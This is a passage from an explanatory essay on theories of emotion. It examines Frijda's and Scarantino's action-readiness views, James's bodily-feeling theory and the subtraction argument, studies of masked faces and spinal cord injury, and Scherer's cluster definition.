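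Frijda and colleagues report that when people rate a past emotional incident for features of control precedence, their total rating correlates with how intense they say the emotion was. This suggests that control precedence increases with the intensity of an emotion. But every incident was emotional, so the correlation can't show that other motives lack control precedence.

### Facial expression as relational behaviour

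Frijda arrived at the idea of readiness by studying faces. In about 1948 he filmed a fellow student while he gave her nylon stockings and fresh strawberries, paid her compliments and set off a firecracker. He asked people to watch the films and describe in their own words what she had experienced. They hardly used emotion words, and instead described what had happened to her or what she was doing, such as pulling back or taking an interest.

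Frijda admitted that the method was primitive, but he kept the conclusion. He thought that a facial expression is part of how a person deals with an event, and that its function is not to tell others what the person feels. People open up to something, shut it out or keep their distance from it, partly with their faces. Widened eyes in surprise, for instance, let in more information. In the obituary *The legacy of Nico H. Frijda (1927–2015)* (2016), Frijda's collaborator Batja Mesquita adds that fear involves the same readiness to take in information, which would explain why people confuse frightened faces with surprised ones.

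In a 1997 study that Mesquita also describes, Frijda and Anna Tcherkassov found that participants labelled faces as well with modes of action readiness as with emotion words. This fits Frijda's view, but the result would be the same if participants first recognised fear and then inferred that a frightened person wants to get away.

If Frijda is right, expression is less independent of action tendency than the usual list of five components suggests. On this view, the terrified passenger who keeps a calm face for a child's sake is still ready to get away but is holding back one of the movements that this readiness would normally produce, so the passenger's fear is not missing a separate component.

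### Frijda in 1986 and in 2014

*The Emotions* defines emotions as modes of readiness to relate to the environment. Some are "tendencies to establish, maintain, or disrupt a relationship with the environment". Others, such as joy and sadness, are a readiness or unreadiness to relate to things in general. In either case the emotion is the readiness itself, which follows appraisal and may precede action.

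Frijda later moved away from this definition. In 2011 he and Gerrod Parrott described emotions as patterns of several components, including a state of readiness. The same readiness can occur in different emotions. Readiness to submit, for example, occurs in both shame and awe, so it cannot by itself distinguish the two.

When Scarantino put the 1986 view to him in the interview, Frijda replied, "I do not exactly hold the view that 'emotions are action tendencies'". He explained that the word "emotion" has no agreed definition and refers broadly to patterns of components. He called action tendencies a major component, and the one with the most direct consequences. He said the core of any emotional reaction is the sequence of appraisal and action readiness, and that without an appraisal there is no urge and no emotion. In a paper published after his death, Frijda (2016) wrote that readiness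 is the basis of the states people call emotions, but that it matters far beyond them. By then he had concluded that nobody should look for a definition of emotion.

Describing Frijda's theory as one of "motivational primacy" is therefore misleading unless the phrase is defined. If it means that an emotion is a state of readiness, it fits the 1986 text but not the interview. If it means that readiness explains more about an emotion than feeling does, it fits both, since Frijda thought that feelings largely reflect states of readiness. If it means that motivation comes first, it fits neither, because appraisal comes before readiness in both.

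The change also affects which states count as emotions. Suppose again that a surgeon's electrode makes a patient want to flee, with no appraisal beforehand. If the urge has control precedence, the patient has an emotion under the 1986 definition but not under the 2014 account, which also requires an appraisal.

### Scarantino's argument

Scarantino defends a stronger thesis than the later Frijda did. In *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, Scarantino and Nielsen (2015) summarize it as the view that emotions are "prioritized action tendencies endowed with intentional content". "Prioritized" means that the tendency has control precedence, and "intentional content" means that it is about something. Scarantino gives the full argument in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*.

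1. Typical emotional actions are impulsive, flexible within limits, and accompanied by bodily changes that the person does not choose. A theory of emotion should explain all three.
2. Beliefs and desires do not explain them, because two people can have the same beliefs and desires while only one of them acts emotionally.
3. Perceptions and feelings do not explain them either, because they make emotional action too rigid or give it the wrong goal.
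4. An action tendency with control precedence does explain them. Its priority accounts for the haste, its general goal leaves room for different means, and preparing for action changes the body.
5. A tendency alone is not about anything. Fear is about danger because it has the function of getting the person to safety when there is danger. It has that function because, in the past, reaching safety in the presence of danger was what led selection to favour it.

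He concludes that an emotion is a prioritized tendency with a function of this kind.

Scarantino supports the second premise with a story about two men who meet an escaped tiger at a circus. Both believe the tiger is dangerous, want to get away, and run. Regular Matt, who works in a bank, trembles, forgets where the nearest exit is and tramples a small child. Twin Matt, a soldier trained not to become afraid, remembers the exit and picks the child up on the way. Both then find their exits locked and recall from a documentary that it is best to stand still. Twin Matt stands still, but Regular Matt can't, and climbs a small tree that the tiger can easily reach.

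Twin Matt's tendency to run gives way as soon as he judges that running is a mistake, while Regular Matt's does not. Control precedence does not otherwise clearly separate them, because Twin Matt also drops what he was doing, looks for a way out and tries something else when the door won't open. A useful test may therefore be whether the tendency resists the person's own judgement. The calm lifeguard would fail it if she could turn back without difficulty on learning that the swimmer was only playing. So would the typist, who would leave "teh" uncorrected if someone called her away. But the test may be too strict for mild emotions, which people often overrule with little effort. Scarantino accepts that control precedence comes in degrees and that some states are neither clearly emotions nor clearly something else.

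The third premise is partly aimed at Prinz, who held that an unpleasant emotion includes a command to have less of that emotion. Scarantino objects that a man facing a tiger could obey this command by taking a pill that stops fear. But fear makes people try to get away from the tiger rather than look for pills, so its goal must concern the tiger and not the feeling.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that emotions involve prioritized tendencies. A theorist could agree and still say that fear is a feeling that produces such a tendency. To conclude that emotions are prioritized tendencies, Scarantino needs the further claim that defining emotion this way is the most useful.

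His formal definition also differs slightly from the slogan, since it identifies an emotion with the control system that produces the tendency. An emotional episode occurs when that system becomes active. Taken literally, this means that people have fear even in dreamless sleep, much as a house has a fire alarm when nothing is burning. To decide whether someone is afraid now, we would have to find out whether the system is active.

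### What the theory explains

One advantage Scarantino claims for this view is that emotions can again explain behaviour. People commonly say that John fired Sam because he was angry. On James's theory this gets the order wrong, because anger is the feeling of bodily changes and actions already under way. The philosopher John Dewey objected in the 1890s that fear and anger would hardly matter to people as much as they do if they did not help explain why people flee and attack. If anger is a readiness to attack, it helps explain why angry employers are more likely to fire people than to reward them.

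Another advantage of defining emotion by action readiness is that researchers can study emotion in animals without first settling whether animals have feelings. Experimenters can already measure how strongly an animal is motivated to avoid or approach something. Frijda applied the idea even to insects. On a camping trip, he pointed out two mating dragonflies to Mesquita and argued that the male's desire was no different from human sexual desire. She disagreed. Measuring how persistently the male approaches would not settle their argument, because someone who thinks emotions are feelings could accept every measurement and still ask whether the dragonfly feels anything. The advantage is real for researchers who already accept the definition, but it is not evidence that the definition is correct.

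Frijda and Scarantino disagree about reflexes. Frijda held that a person is ready to act only if something could still inhibit the action, so a reflex is at best "emotional" in quotation marks. Scarantino counts a reflex as emotional if it has the same goal as some prioritized tendency. Recoiling from an object that suddenly looms up qualifies because its goal is safety, which is also the goal of fear, but the knee jerk and the blink do not. Whether a reflex qualifies, however, depends on how we describe its goal. A blink at a puff of air shares a goal with fear if we describe that goal as avoiding harm, but shares one with no emotion if we describe it as protecting the eye.

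### Hunger and lust

A starving person can think of little but food, keeps looking for it and is hard to distract. If control precedence makes a tendency emotional, intense hunger appears to be an emotion.

This problem is older than Frijda's theory. In 1948 the psychologist Robert Leeper argued that emotions work mainly as motives, which arouse, sustain and direct activity. Duffy replied in *Leeper's 'Motivational Theory of Emotion'* (1948) that she could find nothing in his account that distinguished emotions from other motives. She already doubted that anything could. *Emotion: An Example of the Need for Reorientation in Psychology* (1934) had reviewed the usual candidates, including visceral change, arousal and disorganised behaviour, and argued that each was a matter of degree. Excitement also occurs in hard mental work, for example, and people fumble when they learn any new skill.

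Dalbir Bindra accepted this result in 1969 and built a theory on it. He argued that fear and hunger work in the same way, each arising when a certain bodily state meets the right kind of stimulus, such as the sight of a predator or the smell of food. Each then makes the animal notice certain things and favour certain actions. A hungry animal looks for food and is disposed to eat, and a frightened one looks for a way out and is disposed to flee. Bindra called both "central motive states" and saw no useful distinction between emotions and biological drives.

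Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had offered a way to draw one in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). The paper starts from the assumption that the mind can do only a few things at a time. Much of the time it can finish one goal before starting the next. But some needs can't wait, so the mind also needs an interrupt system. Part of this system must keep watch more or less continuously during the main task, and the system must be able to set that task aside when something urgent comes up. Simon connected emotion with this system, and motivation with whatever controls attention at a given time. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later developed the idea into a theory in which emotions arise from interruptions and conflicts among goals.

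Simon's proposal separates urgent motives from those that can wait, but hunger can be either. He says himself that physiological needs interrupt other activity once they pass a threshold. Suppose hunger reaches that threshold after 15 hours without food. A man who last ate 14 hours ago is still working on his report, and an hour later he puts it down to look for food. If interruption makes a motive emotional, his hunger became an emotion during that hour, but it is more natural to say that it became urgent.

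Interruptions can also be trivial. A doorbell interrupts someone who is reading, usually without causing any emotion. Any information processor, including a computer, could have an interrupt system, and Simon pointed out that simple ones already existed. EPAM, a program that simulated rote learning, could stop learning one syllable when the next appeared. If interruption were sufficient for emotion, EPAM would have had a rudimentary emotion. Simon writes in one place of a close connection between interruption and "much of what is usually called emotional behavior", and in another of "an interruption mechanism, that is, emotion". The first, more cautious version is easier to defend. He also linked interruption to bodily arousal and feeling, though he concentrated on the change of goals.

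Control precedence requires more than interruption. The reader who hears the doorbell can be told to ignore it and go back to the book, and nothing keeps pushing them towards the door. Control precedence therefore rules out the reader's response to the doorbell, but it doesn't rule out the starving person's urge to eat, which has all four features that Scarantino lists.

Frijda and Scarantino also have difficulty excluding drives, because both treat lust as an emotion. Lust depends on a bodily state, responds to a particular kind of stimulus and can take over a person's attention, much as hunger does. Scarantino considers either agreeing with Bindra or replying that hunger, unlike emotions, comes in cycles and belongs to a system that keeps the body's supplies in balance. These differences are real, but they concern what causes the state, not how it controls action. A theorist who relies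 on them is no longer using action readiness to separate emotions from drives. Prinz even reverses the criterion, since he thinks that hunger contains a direct command to act and fear does not, and that this command is what keeps hunger from being an emotion.

The best option for a motivational theorist is probably to accept hunger as an emotion and argue that little depends on it. Scarantino says the choice depends on what theorists gain by grouping the states together and how far they want common sense to set the limits of a theory. That is a reasonable position for someone studying how motives compete for control, but it answers Duffy by giving up the distinction she was looking for. It also doesn't help against Moors, who holds that the same goal-directed process produces both emotional and ordinary action tendencies.

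### Grief, regret, art and contentment

Other states raise the opposite problem, because they seem to be emotions without any readiness to act. Ekman doubted that sadness, amusement, relief, contentment and enjoyment each have their own action tendency. Scarantino and Nielsen discuss a similar point about grief from the philosopher Sabine Döring. A woman whose mother has died cannot undo the loss, so her grief may give her no goal to act on.

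Frijda replied that losing readiness is itself a mode of readiness. He called sadness a "null state", in which a person has stopped engaging with the world, and described joy as free activation without a particular goal. Scarantino prefers to give both a goal. He treats joy as a tendency to relate to things in general, and sadness, grief and depression as tendencies not to.

If being ready to act and not being ready to act both count, the criterion needs control precedence to exclude anything, because everyone is always in some state of readiness. A man lying on the sofa on a free Sunday isn't doing much, but he gets up happily when a friend suggests a walk. A grieving man may turn down the walk, and the next one, and find that nothing he used to enjoy appeals to him. His withdrawal has control precedence because it takes priority over his other goals in a way that the first man's idleness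 does not.

The reply works less well for active grief. A widower may search the house for photographs, hold his wife's clothes and want to talk about her all evening. He is looking for whatever connects him with her, so he is not withdrawing from everything. Frijda's wider notion of readiness fits him better than Scarantino's tendency not to relate, because it includes readiness for mental actions, such as remembering her and wishing they had had more time together.

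Mental readiness also helps with the case of the retired teacher who regrets turning down a job abroad. He can no longer take the job, but he may keep going over the decision and imagining the life he might have had. If these thoughts intrude while he is trying to read, his regret has control precedence even though his pulse and face do not change. But other absorbing thoughts may qualify too. Someone stuck on a crossword clue may keep returning to it through dinner and lose track of the conversation. Tomkins would call that interest, which he counted among the primary affects, but many people would call it thinking rather than emotion.

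Many philosophers have seen aesthetic emotions as detached from action. Frijda answered that a person moved by a painting is ready to stay with it, contemplate it, remember it later and perhaps own it. This is plausible for someone who can't bring themselves to leave a painting. It also improves on Simon's account, since Simon conceded in a footnote that his theory probably didn't explain intense emotion at a concert, where the listener's arousal doesn't come from an interruption.

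Contentment is the hardest case. A woman sits on her porch after a good dinner, pleased with the evening. Frijda could say that she is ready to maintain her present relationship with the world, since his 1986 definition covers maintaining relationships as well as changing them. But this readiness doesn't take priority over other things. If the phone rings she answers it, and if it starts to rain she goes in. She may have action readiness, but with very little control precedence. A motivational theorist must either say that contentment is not an emotion or allow some emotions without control precedence. The second option would also make the tendency to order spicy food an emotion, unless some other condition excluded it.

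### Readiness that a person feels

The philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni combine readiness with feeling in their attitudinal theory. As Scarantino explains it, the theory holds that an emotion is the experience of one's body being ready to act towards something. For example, to fear a dog is to feel one's body prepare to avoid it, and to be sad is to feel one's body as if something prevented it from engaging with an object.

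They call emotions attitudes because different emotions can have the same content, just as a person can believe or merely hope that it will rain. A father who hears of a shooting at a local nursery is afraid that his daughter is there. If his former wife had agreed to take her to a singing lesson instead, he might be angry that she is there. Both emotions have the same content, that she is at the nursery, but in fear he feels ready to protect her and in anger he feels ready to retaliate.

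This version does not help with hunger, since hungry people also feel ready to eat. Scarantino writes that Deonna and Teroni don't say what makes a tendency emotional and presumably rely on its aim, such as avoiding danger. Their theory also has more trouble with quiet emotions than Frijda's does. A card player may regret how he played a hand without noticing anything in his body. He may be ready to go over the hand again in his mind, but that readiness is not a felt preparation of the body.

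Deonna and Teroni differ from Scarantino mainly in making feeling necessary for emotion. Scarantino thinks feelings often accompany prioritized tendencies and may make them more effective, but he allows emotions without them. Frijda used the example of a man who slams a door while shouting that he isn't angry, though everyone else can see that he is. Deonna and Teroni could agree that the man is angry, but only if he feels his readiness to attack without being able to report it. Scarantino would require only that the readiness had taken control.

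## Feeling and bodily change as requirements

A man who slams a door while shouting that he isn't angry is a problem for some claims about feeling but not for others. If anger is a feeling, or must include one, he can be angry only if he feels something, but if anger usually causes a feeling and can occur without it, he can be angry and feel nothing. These claims are easy to confuse because the feeling is present in most cases, and they then lead to the same conclusion.

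James's theory requires bodily change as well as feeling.

### James's subtraction argument

James thought that the sight of a bear sets off trembling, a racing heart and stirrings in the gut by reflex, and that fear is the feeling of these changes as they occur. This reverses the common-sense view that people tremble because they are afraid. As evidence, he recalled that as a boy of seven or eight he watched someone bleed a horse, stirred the bucket of blood out of curiosity, and fainted, although he had felt no fear or disgust. A friend who suffered attacks of dread also told him that the dread seemed to leave as soon as he managed to breathe deeply and hold himself upright.

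Such cases suggest that the body can react before a person feels any emotion, and that calming the body can calm the feeling. They don't show that the feeling contains nothing else. For that, James relied on the thought experiment that Díaz later gave to ordinary speakers:

1. Imagine a strong emotion, such as fear.
2. Take away every feeling of its bodily symptoms, including the quick heartbeat, shallow breathing, trembling lips and weak limbs.
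3. Only "a cold and neutral state of intellectual perception" remains, such as the judgement that it would be best to run.
4. The emotion therefore consisted of the bodily feelings.

The third step predicts what people will find when they try this. Díaz tested the prediction in *Emotions and the body* by asking 189 people to imagine a frightening, sad or offensive situation, first with the bodily feelings that James lists and then without them. Even without them, 77.3% said they would probably or definitely still be afraid, sad or angry, although the average rating fell from 3.76 to 3.09 on a four-point scale. In a second study, 73 people recalled a real event vividly enough to feel the emotion again. When they imagined feeling no changes in their bodies, their average rating fell from 4.05 to 3.45 on a scale from 0 to 6. Eleven of the 80 people who completed this study had reported some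 emotion but no bodily changes before they tried to subtract anything.

These results do not seem to come from people misunderstanding the task, which is how James explained the disagreement he expected. Answers were unrelated to how reflective people were or how much attention they paid to their bodies, and most of those who said the emotion would disappear gave the reason James would have given. A better reply for James is that participants may have used "afraid" for the cold judgement itself. About a third of those who said the emotion would remain justified this by their evaluation of the situation. In *The Physical Basis of Emotion* (1894), a reply to his critics, James wrote that when someone is "afraid" of getting wet and buys an umbrella, this fear may be little more than the expectation of something unpleasant. Díaz's studies show how people apply emotion words, so they are weaker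 evidence about what the remaining experience would be like.

Another difficulty is that when James subtracts the body from anger, he also removes the "impulse to vigorous action", and when he subtracts it from grief, he removes the tears and sobs. If the anger then disappears, it might be because the action tendency is missing.

The fourth step would not follow even if everyone agreed with the third. If we keep the pounding heart and trembling but take away any sense that the bear is dangerous, what remains might seem more like the effects of too much coffee than like fear. By James's reasoning, fear would then consist of the sense of danger. At most, subtraction identifies something we can't imagine an emotion without, and there may be several such things. Not everyone would include bodily changes among them. Díaz quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum as saying she would still count herself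 as grieving if her pulse had never risen above sixty.

### A question about feeling

James's own words give some support to Scherer's charge that he asked about emotion when he meant feeling. As Sander points out, James's 1894 article opens by describing a theory of "emotional consciousness". James also concedes in the article that the dispute has become almost one about words. He had assumed that "emotion" meant the bodily commotion a person feels, while some of his critics used it for a milder pleasure or displeasure in the object.

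But James was not confused if he thought an emotion simply is a conscious state. Calling this a mistake assumes Scherer's view that feeling is one component among several. The charge is more useful for showing the limits of what James's theory could establish. Even if he was right that bodily changes produce the feeling of fear, an appraisal might have produced those changes. Sander suggests that James and his opponents may partly have been describing different components.

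Feelings may have sources other than bodily arousal. According to Sander, Frijda held that emotional experience reflects arousal, but also appraisal, action readiness, and pleasantness or unpleasantness. If so, someone who stopped feeling their body could still feel uncertain or have an urge to get away. Sander leaves open whether people feel such things directly or only through the body.

### Reasons to make feeling necessary

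LeDoux, who described the fast route from the thalamus to the amygdala, later decided that "fear" should refer only to the conscious experience. He argues that the circuits that detect threats and produce freezing or a racing heart are separate from those that make a person feel afraid. Images of threats that are hidden from awareness can activate the amygdala in people who report no fear. He also thinks that confusing the two has misdirected the search for anxiety drugs, because a drug that stops a rat from freezing may not relieve a person's feeling of anxiety.

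These are good reasons to use two terms, but they don't determine which process should be called fear. Researchers could call the threat response "fear" and the experience "the feeling of fear", much as the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs separates an emotion from the experience of it. LeDoux could reply that his usage is closer to what patients mean when they ask for help with fear.

In Barrett's theory, by contrast, the brain makes an emotion by using concepts such as anger or worry to interpret sensations from the body in a particular situation. The same churning stomach may be hunger outside a bakery and worry in a hospital waiting room. Since an emotion on this view is a way of making sense of how one feels, a person who felt nothing would seem to have nothing to interpret.

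A feeling need not seem to be about oneself. Anderson, Siegel and colleagues (2012), including Barrett, write that affect shapes how people experience the world "even when people are largely unaware of the affective changes". Someone might find a stranger unpleasant, for example, without noticing that they themselves feel bad. If that counts as feeling, the requirement that an emotion include feeling is much easier to meet than it first appears.

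### Hidden faces and a fruit drink

Many researchers accept that something a person never notices can set off an emotional reaction, but assume that the person will feel the reaction itself. *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005) tested this assumption with 39 students, who first rated how thirsty they were. The students then judged whether faces on a screen were male or female. Each visible face was neutral, and a hidden face appeared for 16 milliseconds just before it. After a first round with neutral hidden faces, each student was shown eight hidden faces that were all happy, all neutral or all angry. In a later recognition test, the students identified the hidden faces correctly 51.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

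After the faces, the students rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt and poured themselves a lemon-lime drink, with half of them pouring the drink first. The table gives the estimates for thirsty students, meaning those one standard deviation above average in thirst.

| Measure | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
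| Amount drunk | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Pleasantness (−5 to 5) | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| Arousal (−5 to 5) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Thirsty students drank nearly four times as much after being shown happy faces as after angry ones, but did not report feeling better. If anything, they reported feeling slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. The faces had no reliable effect on students who were not thirsty. The effect sizes are rough estimates because there were so few participants. A later round with the opposite expression produced no significant effects.

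In a second study, 29 students took one sip and rated their mood on 20 adjectives, such as "irritable" and "scared". Among those who rated the drink immediately, thirsty students would pay 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Their mood ratings again did not differ between the happy and angry faces.

Winkielman and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a change in mood, but argue that a reaction that altered drinking so much should have been strong enough to notice. This assumes that the more a reaction affects behaviour, the more strongly the person would feel it, yet they also think that different mechanisms may produce the behaviour and the feeling. Something conscious also changed in the second study, where thirsty students said they wanted about half a cup more after happy faces, and only a sip or two after angry ones. Perhaps they experienced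 the reaction as a desire for the drink instead of a mood. However, the faces did not change how delicious they said the drink was, which counts against this explanation.

Even if the students felt nothing, they may not have had an emotion. The researchers chose the faces to produce a generally positive or negative reaction, and they say earlier studies had mostly found that people's responses to hidden expressions differed only in this way. They leave to future work whether hidden faces can produce distinct states that would fully deserve the name "unconscious emotion". A student who pours less after angry faces is not obviously angry or afraid. The experiment is therefore better evidence for unconscious affect than for unconscious anger or fear, although a theorist who counts every positive or negative reaction as an emotion could not make this distinction.

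In a later chapter, published in *Emotion, Consciousness, and Social Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Sher (2011) ask which components of emotion must be conscious and which can operate without awareness. Dividing the problem this way is useful because an unnoticed cause, an unnoticed appraisal and an unfelt emotion are different things.

### Anger that a person doesn't recognise

Frijda's examples involve specific emotions. Besides the man at the door, he mentioned in his interview with Scarantino someone who belittles another person's remark and denies being jealous. It would be odd to call anger or jealousy merely a positive or negative reaction.

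But a person can feel an emotion without recognising it. The man at the door may feel hot and tense and put it down to impatience or a bad day. Díaz, in *Against Emotions as Feelings*, considers two ways of explaining such cases while keeping the idea that feeling is essential. The person may feel the emotion without reflecting on it, or the supposed unconscious emotion may be only a disposition to have emotions. A woman who has resented her sister for years without realising it may have such a disposition, which shows whenever they talk about their parents. The second explanation doesn't fit the man, because he is slamming the door now.

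Díaz rejects both explanations and argues that emotions are attitudes that need not be felt. The suggestion that people feel emotions without reflecting on them is hard to disprove, since the main evidence that the man feels nothing is his own report, which may be wrong. It is also hard to confirm. Someone who infers from the slammed door that the man must feel angry has assumed that anger always includes a feeling. It would help to have evidence of the feeling that doesn't depend on that assumption, such as his saying later that he had felt hot and tense but hadn't thought of it as anger.

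### Tiredness, hunger and pain

Even if every emotion includes a feeling, many feelings are not emotions. Sander includes tiredness, cold and hunger among the bodily states that people can feel without emotion. These states are a particular problem for James, because tiredness seems to fit his description of an emotion as a feeling of changes in the body.

James can't exclude tiredness after a long walk from the emotions by saying that it comes from walking and not from perceiving something exciting, because he also believed that bodily changes can produce an emotion without any such perception. On his view, if someone's breath catches, their heart flutters and their stomach sinks for no reason, the feeling of this combination is dread.

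James's critic W. L. Worcester raised a similar problem in the 1890s, pointing out that shivering from cold doesn't make people frightened. James replied that shivering is only one of the bodily changes in fear, and that the changes in the internal organs are missing when someone shivers from cold. This reply explains shivering, but someone with bad flu may feel weak, sick and shaky all over. James would have to say that the pattern of changes in flu differs from that of every emotion.

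There is some evidence that people associate emotions with different bodily patterns. Díaz, in *Experimental Philosophy of Emotion*, describes an experiment in which people read stories and then coloured in outlines of the body to show where they felt more or less activity. In 48% of cases, researchers could tell from the drawings which of seven kinds of story someone had read, compared with 14% for guessing. This is far from a unique pattern for each emotion, and expressions such as "my blood is boiling" may have influenced participants. Distinct patterns also would not explain why some belong to emotions and others to illnesses. Prinz adds that challenges in the environment reliably cause the bodily changes in emotion, and that these changes prepare the person to deal with those challenges. This helps to exclude flu, but it does so by adding a condition about the situation to the feeling.

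Pain is harder to separate from emotion because it is unpleasant and makes people want to get away from whatever is hurting them. James distinguished the two in a footnote after a minor operation. He could bear some strong, clearly located pains, but certain faint ones felt so poisonous that he could not accept their continuing. The faint pains brought on shrinking, sickness and dread, which he regarded as an emotion added to the pain. On his view, dread at the thought of another night with a toothache is an emotion, but the toothache itself is not.

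### What spinal cord injury shows

Watson required bodily change but not feeling, so the bodily requirement also needs a separate test. "Bodily change" can mean peripheral arousal, such as a faster heartbeat, sweating or tense muscles. It can also mean the brain's regulation of the body, including commands that the organs never carry out, or simulated feedback, in which the brain represents a bodily change that has not taken place. A woman waiting for the result of a biopsy might have all three, but an injury or a drug could remove one and leave the others.

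In *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, Cannon (1927) argued that the qualities of emotion come from centres below the cortex, not from the internal organs or muscles. He cited cats that still behaved emotionally after surgeons had removed their sympathetic nervous system, the nerves that prepare the body for exertion, although this behaviour could not show what the cats felt.

James had hoped to find a patient with no bodily sensation who could describe his emotions. The best case he found in 1884 was a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who had sensation only in one eye and one ear. The boy showed shame, grief and anger, but nobody had asked whether he felt them. In 1894 James cited a 44-year-old man with almost no sensation inside or outside his body, who said that he neither loved nor disliked anyone. This seemed to support James's theory, although the man also often feared that his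 daughter was dead. James admitted that damage to the nervous system might have caused the apathy and the numbness separately.

Spinal cord injuries are a better test because they interrupt both the brain's commands to the body below the injury and the signals coming back. In *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, Hohmann (1966) interviewed 25 injured men about their emotions before and after the injury. They generally reported less anger, fear and sexual excitement afterwards. All five men with neck injuries felt less fear, four of them much less. One said that when he faced a difficult exam, he called himself afraid but was not "all tense and shaky" as he used to be. However, most of the men became more sentimental, and cried more easily or felt a lump in the throat. This may fit James's theory, since a spinal injury leaves most of the nerves of the face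 and throat intact.

Hohmann was himself paraplegic, which helped the men speak openly. Some of them had given another interviewer a different account because they didn't want to seem odd. But Hohmann had expected to find less emotion, and some of the men were remembering feelings from more than ten years earlier.

Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, tried to avoid these problems in a study of 37 patients. They trained interviewers in theories on both sides and asked patients to recall two similar events, one from before the injury and one from after it. Patients marked which statements applied to each event. Some described bodily symptoms, such as trembling hands. Others, which the researchers called mental, described appraisals and urges, such as having no control or wanting to say something nasty.

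| Emotion | Patients | Mental score before and after | Bodily score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 23 | 10.8, then 13.1 | 7.6, then 7.6 |
| Anger | 32 | 14.8, then 16.7 | 4.7, then 4.8 |

Only the rise in the mental score for fear was statistically significant. The scores don't refute James, because he expected appraisals to remain without bodily feelings. The bodily scores also stayed level on average, so most patients evidently still had, or thought they had, bodily symptoms.

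The patients' direct ratings are harder for James to explain. On average they reported stronger emotion on 18 of 20 scales, with significant rises in the intensity of anger, grief and sentimentality. Even the 14 patients with neck injuries reported stronger emotion on 16 of the scales. These patients may have had more to be angry or sad about after their injuries, which could have hidden some loss of feeling. Still, the ratings are difficult to reconcile with a general decline in emotion. Díaz also cites a 2002 study by Pilar Cobos and colleagues that found no decline even after complete injuries in the neck.

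Together, these studies make it unlikely that people need normal feedback from the body to feel strong emotion. They don't show that people can feel emotion with no feedback at all, because hormones and nerves outside the spinal cord still carry signals. They also don't test whether the brain's regulation of the body is necessary, since the patients' brains could still send commands. A definition that requires such regulation would need to be more specific, because the brain regulates the body all the time.

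The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio suggested that the brain can simulate bodily feedback when the real signals are missing. Díaz objects that this assumes people feel emotion only if they feel their bodies, which many of his participants denied. Simulation might still explain why some patients report symptoms they can hardly sense. But anyone who accepts simulation as a substitute for real feedback requires only that the brain represent a bodily change, not that one occur. James required an actual change, since he thought people feel bodily changes when sensory nerves carry signals about them to the brain.

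### What the body contributes

One of Hohmann's patients, paralysed from the neck down, dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he couldn't reach it. He eventually put it out, and was surprised that he hadn't felt afraid. His body didn't produce the feeling, even though he could have burned to death.

If bodily arousal matters in itself, a drug that blocked it completely would end a speaker's stage fright even if she felt as terrified as before. Few people other than a behaviourist such as Watson would accept that. If the body matters because it is a source of feeling, another source could replace it, and the studies of spinal injury suggest that people may have one.

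The body might instead matter because it can be injured, starve and die, so events can be good or bad for the person. This comes close to Lazarus's condition that something must be at stake. But people often care about things that have no direct connection with their bodies, as when the retired teacher regrets the job he turned down. A theorist could try to trace his concern back to the needs of a living body, though this would take many steps. Even if that succeeded, it would be a reason to require a body with needs, not a faster heartbeat when he remembers the job.

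## Cluster definitions and the case for dropping the category

If appraisal of relevance is enough for an emotion, noticing a typing error counts as one. If control precedence is enough, so does intense hunger, and if bodily change is required, quiet regret is left out. Some theorists have responded to such failures by defining emotion by a set of typical features rather than a single mark. Others conclude that the states people call emotions do not form a scientific category, and that researchers should study something else.

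### A kind with typical features

In his 2022 proposal, Scherer treats emotion as a homeostatic property cluster, a kind whose members share most of a set of properties because some causal process keeps those properties together. Biological species are the standard example. Tigers typically have stripes, four legs and a diet of meat, but a tiger with three legs and no stripes is still a tiger because it has the ancestry and most of the genes that normally produce all these traits.

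The properties in Scherer's cluster are the five components and some further design features, such as duration. He thinks the components repeatedly influence one another, so they are not independent. For example, a man who suffers a loss may at first want to hit out at someone, but when he remembers that the loss was his own fault, his evaluation changes and the urge changes with it.

A cluster definition works better than a single criterion for many borderline cases. The terrified passenger with the calm face lacks expression, and the contented woman on her porch has no urgent tendency to act, but each has enough of the other features to plausibly count as having an emotion. Groping for the soap has every feature to a slight degree, which puts it near the edge of the category.

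Scherer also allows subtypes of emotion with different profiles. Short, intense emotions with strong bodily responses might form one subtype, and quiet, reflective ones another. He suggests that theorists who cannot agree on a common definition could at least limit their theories to a subtype. James's theory would then cover only the bodily subtype, so the quiet delight of solving a problem would not be a counterexample.

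### Which features count, and how many are enough

Psychiatrists already use definitions of this kind. DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, lists nine symptoms of major depression and requires at least five of them over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Two patients can qualify with only one symptom in common. To write this rule, psychiatrists had to decide which symptoms to list, which to give special weight, and how many to require. Scherer has not made these decisions for emotion. He offers his table as an illustration and asks theorists to work out the features and the criteria together.

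Three cases show why the decisions matter. The table marks each feature as present or absent, which is cruder than Scherer's graded ratings. It lists the five components first, followed by two other features that he considers typical of emotion.

| Feature | Passenger's hidden fear | Teacher's quiet regret | Starving person's hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bodily change | Yes | No | Yes |
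| Action tendency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expression | No | No | No |
| Feeling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Score out of five** | **4** | **2** | **3** |
| Focus on a particular event | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes quickly with new information | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Score out of seven** | **6** | **4** | **3** |

On the five components alone, hunger scores higher than regret. Adding the two extra features reverses the order, since the teacher might stop regretting the job abroad if he learned that the firm had soon closed, whereas news does not relieve hunger. If an emotion must have at least three of the seven features, both states qualify. If it must have four, only regret does, and if it must have five, neither does. If appraisal counts three times as much as each other component, regret outscores hunger by 4 to 3 even on the original five.

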